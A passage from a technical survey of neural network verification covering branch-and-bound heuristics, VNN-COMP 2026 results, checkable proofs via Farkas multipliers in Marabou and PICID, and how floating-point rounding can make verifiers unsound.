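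DRG-BaB takes the failing input from the linear function that the backward pass has already computed. This function is largest at a corner of the input box, which the verifier can find from the signs of the function's coefficients. The method then scores each unstable neuron by its relaxation error at that input and its coefficient in the backward pass, counting only errors that push towards a violation.

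In the two-neuron network, the root bound is x1 + 2. It is largest when x1 = 1, and x2 can be at either end of its range, so we can use (1, −1). The real output there is 2, so this input is not a counterexample. The chord for a is too high by 1 and the chord for b is exact, so the rule splits on a. In the case a ≥ 0, the corner is (1, 1), where only the chord for b is too high. The rule therefore produces the search tree in the table above.

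Li and colleagues report smaller search trees and shorter running times than established rules produce on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They say existing rules do not account for the cause of a failure. That criticism is fair for rules based on width, but less so for filtered smart branching, which directly measures the effect of its candidate splits.

### Skipping inputs that are already safe

A failed bound can still prove the property for part of the region. In the two-neuron network, y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 2 does not prove the limit of 2.5 everywhere, but it does for every input with x1 ≤ 0.5. The verifier can discard those inputs and continue with x1 between 0.5 and 1. Both neurons now have the range [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], which lowers their chords, and the new bound is

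```
y1 + y2  ≤  0.8·(a + 0.5) + 0.8·(b + 0.5)  =  1.6·x1 + 0.8  ≤  2.4
```

This proves the limit without any splitting. For a limit of 2.2, the verifier has to discard inputs three times before the bound is low enough.

Clip-and-Verify, introduced earlier for its exact search along one multiplier, builds this idea into branch and bound. It removes inputs that are already safe and uses linear constraints to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. The α,β-CROWN team, which added the method to its verifier in 2025, describes it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The team says the method can cut both problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions, which show that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

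NeuralSAT, another verifier, reuses information from failed combinations of on/off choices through conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination proves impossible, NeuralSAT records a clause that rules it out, so the search doesn't examine it again elsewhere. The cuts in BICCOS serve a similar purpose, but they are linear inequalities used in computing the bound.

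### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP best shows how well these methods work together. Its regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams chose among cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which gave small and large benchmarks equal weight.

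| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |

The wrong answers include counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Without its wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have placed third. It solved 89 percent of one benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero, and it finished only 88 points behind PyRAT.

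Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the techniques described so far, including zonotopes, slope optimisation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

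Splitting helps most clearly on two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The baseline SuperSimple, which does not branch, proved none of their properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. This is partly because the benchmarks exclude images that a plain CROWN pass could verify.

### Properties that compare two runs

The competition also introduced a new file format that can express relational properties, which involve several runs of a network or several networks. Monotonicity, for example, requires a larger input to produce a larger output.

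Relaxations can be especially loose when a verifier compares two networks. Suppose it has to show that the two-neuron network and an identical copy give the same output on the same input. The true difference is always 0, but at the input (0, 0) the triangles allow one copy to output 2 and the other 0, because the relaxation doesn't require both copies to have the same error. Splitting on both a and b removes this gap if each condition applies to both copies.

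Two new benchmarks in the competition's extended track used the aircraft networks in this format, with 50 instances each. On one, called "isomorphic", α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. On the other, which tested monotonicity, all 50 properties were false, and all three tools found a counterexample to each.

### What remains unsolved

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. It failed to solve 209 instances in total, and 205 of them came from seven benchmarks:

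| Benchmark | Networks | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Unsolved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | small vision transformers | 62.5% | 61.5% | 77 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks | 64.5% | 80.0% | 40 of 200 |
| CORA | fully connected classifiers | 85.0% | 84.4% | 28 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet | residual network | 87.5% | 88.5% | 23 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional classifiers | new in 2026 | 63.3% | 22 of 60 |
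| Traffic signs | networks with weights of ±1 | 95.6% | 80.0% | 9 of 45 |
| YOLO | simplified object detector | 84.7% | 91.7% | 6 of 72 |

The totals for the two years are not comparable, because the 2025 regular track had only 16 benchmarks. The instances within a benchmark also change. On one benchmark that α,β-CROWN solved completely in both years, the number of true properties rose from 39 to 45. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the increase on CIFAR-100 is probably too large to be chance. The drop on traffic signs doesn't measure the quality of bounds, because no tool proved a property on that benchmark in either year and all the solved instances were counterexamples.

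The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, some of which alter only a single pixel. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters but account for more than a third of the unsolved instances. They contain softmax and products of variables, which cannot be split into cases by fixing a neuron on or off.

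One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. This result calls for caution because ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's creators had also removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

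Many time limits were short, at 100 seconds for the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and 30 seconds for CORA. A longer search would therefore solve some of the unsolved instances. More time is less likely to help with the certified-training benchmark, which includes 18 of the properties that timed out in the 1,000-second test described earlier.

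## Multipliers as a checkable proof, and the effect of rounding

A counterexample is easy to check, but a "proved" verdict usually comes with no evidence. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs in them are inevitable. Even in VNN-COMP, a verifier that wrongly reports "proved" generally loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. But a verifier that uses duality already computes the evidence, because its multipliers form a proof, which a much simpler program can check.

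### Checking a bound without trusting the solver

By weak duality, any multipliers give a valid upper bound, so the check doesn't depend on how they were found. The checker evaluates the dual function at the multipliers and tests whether the result is at most zero. For the dual that gives each neuron in the two-neuron network its own copy of the inputs, the proof of the limit 2.5 is just the pair (0, −1), and the checker only has to evaluate two functions at four corners each. If a bug had produced (0, 0) instead, the bound would be 4 and the check would fail.

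Branch and bound needs a proof for each case that it contains no counterexample, which usually means that some system of linear inequalities has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers can always prove this. For a system Ax ≤ b, exactly one of these statements is true:

```
some x satisfies      Ax ≤ b
some λ ≥ 0 satisfies  Aᵀλ = 0  and  b · λ < 0
```

If the second statement is true, multiplying each inequality by its entry of λ and adding them up gives 0 ≤ b · λ, which is false because b · λ is negative. So no x can satisfy the system. The harder half of the lemma is that a suitable λ exists whenever the system has no solution.

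Checking λ takes far less work than finding it. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states that a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 constraints, so the other entries of λ can be zero.

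### One list of multipliers for each case

The search tree for the two-neuron network ended in three cases. A counterexample would need y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5. In each case, adding this inequality to the ones below gives 0 ≤ −0.5. Each multiplier is 1 unless the table gives another number.

| Case | Inequalities to add to y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5 |
|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | y1 ≤ 0, y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, x1 ≤ 1 (times 1/2), −x2 ≤ 1 (times 1/2) |
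| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | y1 ≤ x1 + x2, y2 ≤ x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 (times 2) |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | y1 ≤ x1 + x2, y2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 |

There are four variables, and no case uses more than five inequalities, as the theorem about d + 1 constraints allows.

The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each inequality holds in its case. For example, the first row uses a chord that is valid only if b lies between −2 and 2, so the proof also has to establish that range.

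A complete proof is therefore a tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf. Each list is short, but a hard search can produce exponentially many leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

### Proof production in Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to the verifier Marabou. They use a version of Farkas' lemma for equations AV = 0 in which every variable has a range. The equations have no solution within the ranges exactly when some vector w makes

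```
maximum of  w · (AV)  over  l ≤ V ≤ u
```

negative. This is the dual function again, with every equation moved into the objective and nothing else to maximise. The entries of w can have either sign and don't have to satisfy any equations.

Marabou solves its linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly forms new equations by adding multiples of old ones. The proof module records those multiples. A run may tighten the variables' ranges many thousands of times, so storing a proof for each step would take too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, one to justify its current upper limit and one to justify its current lower limit, and updates them whenever a limit changes.

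Some deductions about ReLUs are not combinations of linear equations. For instance, if a neuron's output is at most 5, then so is its input. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with a vector that proves the starting bound and the name of the rule that gives the new one. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries about the aircraft networks. Marabou reported 113 properties as proved, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves in 16 of the proofs. cvc5, a slower solver that uses exact arithmetic, then showed in under 20 seconds each that all 77 cases were empty. Marabou's answers were therefore right despite errors in some of its multipliers.

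Recording the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the queries. However, the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so 5.7 percent understates what a user gives up. The proofs also start only after Marabou preprocesses the query, so they would not reveal a mistake in preprocessing.

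### Who checks the checker

Marabou's checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it could make rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. This let them prove that parts of the checker are correct, including the Farkas test and the test that the splits cover all cases. The new checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

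Shorter proofs help any checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that traces which lemmas each contradiction depends on and deletes the others. On the paper's benchmarks, the method cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. Carcara, an independent program, checks them in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than the verifier. PICID also uses the multipliers to speed up its search. If the proof for a case doesn't depend on one of the splits that led there, PICID leaves that split out of the clause it learns, so the clause excludes more of the search space.

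The table shows what happened to each property that the parallel version of PICID reported as proved.

| Benchmark | Proved | Proof passed | Gap or error in proof | Checker ran out of time or memory | No proof produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

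Of the 532 proof checks that finished, 527 passed, which matches the paper's reported success rate of over 99 percent. Those 527 make up 88 percent of the 598 properties reported as proved. Most of the others had no proof to check because preprocessing had already settled them.

The failures on Cersyve, a benchmark of networks with at most 198 neurons, show why the check is useful. On one query, PICID reported a proof, but the original Marabou found a counterexample. PICID's answer was wrong, but the gaps in its proof marked the cases where the error could have occurred.

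Checkable proofs still slow verification down. On the aircraft networks, NeuralSAT proved 135 properties in less time than PICID took to prove 110. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's results had a proof that passed, and its checker repeatedly calls a mixed-integer solver that uses floating point. PICID leaves out the fast bound-propagation methods because proofs for them are harder to write down. In principle, the slopes and multipliers of β-CROWN could serve as a proof, but a checker would need them for every case and for every hidden range that the bounds rely on.

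*TorchLean* (2026) describes a way to use a fast verifier without trusting it. The verifier exports its bounds and certificates, and a small checker written in Lean tests them against a formal definition of the network. A version of α,β-CROWN that would run entirely inside Lean is still in development.

### How rounding can prove something false

A loose relaxation makes a verifier incomplete but not unsound. Rounding can make it unsound, because it can lower a bound as well as raise it, possibly below the true maximum.

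Computers usually store numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision. Suppose a verifier works with four digits and computes its upper bound on the violation as 1000 + 0.4 − 1000. The sum 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, so the computed bound is 0. The verifier reports the property as proved, although the correct bound is 0.4 and the property may be false.

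Directed rounding prevents this. When the verifier computes an upper bound, it rounds each intermediate result up instead of to the nearest number, except for quantities that will be subtracted, which it must round down. The first sum then becomes 1001 and the bound becomes 1. That is looser than 0.4 but valid, so rounding now adds only a little incompleteness.

Linear programming solvers present a further difficulty, because the multipliers they return satisfy the dual equations only approximately. *Safe Bounds in Linear and Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, by Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), shows how to correct for this afterwards. Suppose the problem is to maximise c · x subject to Ax ≤ b, with each x_i between l_i and u_i. For any λ ≥ 0, let r = c − Aᵀλ be the error in the dual equations. Then

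```
c · x  ≤  λ · b  +  r · x  ≤  λ · b  +  sum of max(r_i·l_i, r_i·u_i)
```

If the multipliers are exact, r is zero and the last term disappears, but if they are slightly wrong, the last term raises the bound enough to keep it valid. The verifier needs directed rounding only for this final calculation, so the solver can work in ordinary floating point.

In the two-neuron network, the triangle program's bound of 3 comes from adding the two chords and x1 ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 for the first chord. Without the correction, the bound would be 2.999, which is below the program's true optimum. The errors are 0.001 in the coefficient of y1 and 0.0005 in each of the coefficients of x1 and x2, so the correction adds 0.002 + 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.003, and the safe bound is 3.002.

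A checker can also avoid rounding. Every floating-point number is a fraction, so the checker can read the multipliers as fractions and compute exactly, as Carcara does. Marabou's version of Farkas' lemma suits this well because a small error in w changes the maximum only slightly, and the proof still passes if the maximum stays negative.

### The network that actually runs

Even an exact proof may not apply to the deployed network, because most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding makes the output depend on the order of the operations. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 − 1000 gives 0, but 1000 − 1000 + 0.4 gives 0.4. Software libraries use different orders for speed, so the same weights can compute slightly different functions on different machines.

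*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that an attacker can exploit rounding error. Jia and Rinard tested Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier with five ways of running the same convolutional networks. They chose images that the verifier reported as robust by only a tiny margin, and searched for a permitted change that altered the label when the network ran. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10.

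Jia and Rinard made these images by adjusting the brightness of ordinary ones until the margin was almost zero, so the one-quarter rate does not apply to verified images in general. But someone who can choose the input can defeat a guarantee that was proved only for real arithmetic.

A loose bound gives some accidental protection against rounding errors. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove a property with such a small margin. This protection is unreliable, because Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted CROWN's proofs too when they could also design the network.

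Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary gives no guarantee against rounding errors, because a network can magnify them by any amount. A sound method has to bound the rounding errors of the deployed network as well as its own. Some verifiers do this by tracking rounding through each layer, but the result applies only to a particular way of running the network. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error completely.

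The leading tools differ on floating-point soundness. In the team descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers state that their tool maintains it, while α,β-CROWN's entry lists ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and contains no such claim.

### The tolerance rule in VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding also affects counterexamples, since a tool and the competition organisers may compute different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem, because a property that holds on the stated region may fail on a slightly larger one. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be counted as correct.

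For example, the two-neuron network has a true maximum of 2, so an output limit of 2.00005 holds. But if inputs may exceed their range by 0.0001, then (1.0001, 0) is allowed and gives 2.0002, an apparent counterexample to a true property.

In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output. If the output satisfied the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output missed those conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample went into a separate class. It still earned full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise a reported proof.

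The separate class exists because a genuine counterexample close to the limit can appear to miss it when another program runs the network. Under this rule, two tools can both earn points for opposite answers. With the limit of 2.00005, the input (1, 0) gives 2 and misses the limit by 0.00005, so a tool that returned it would score as well as one that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so using one fixed version of it makes the verdict in these borderline cases reproducible but does not show what the network would output in real arithmetic.
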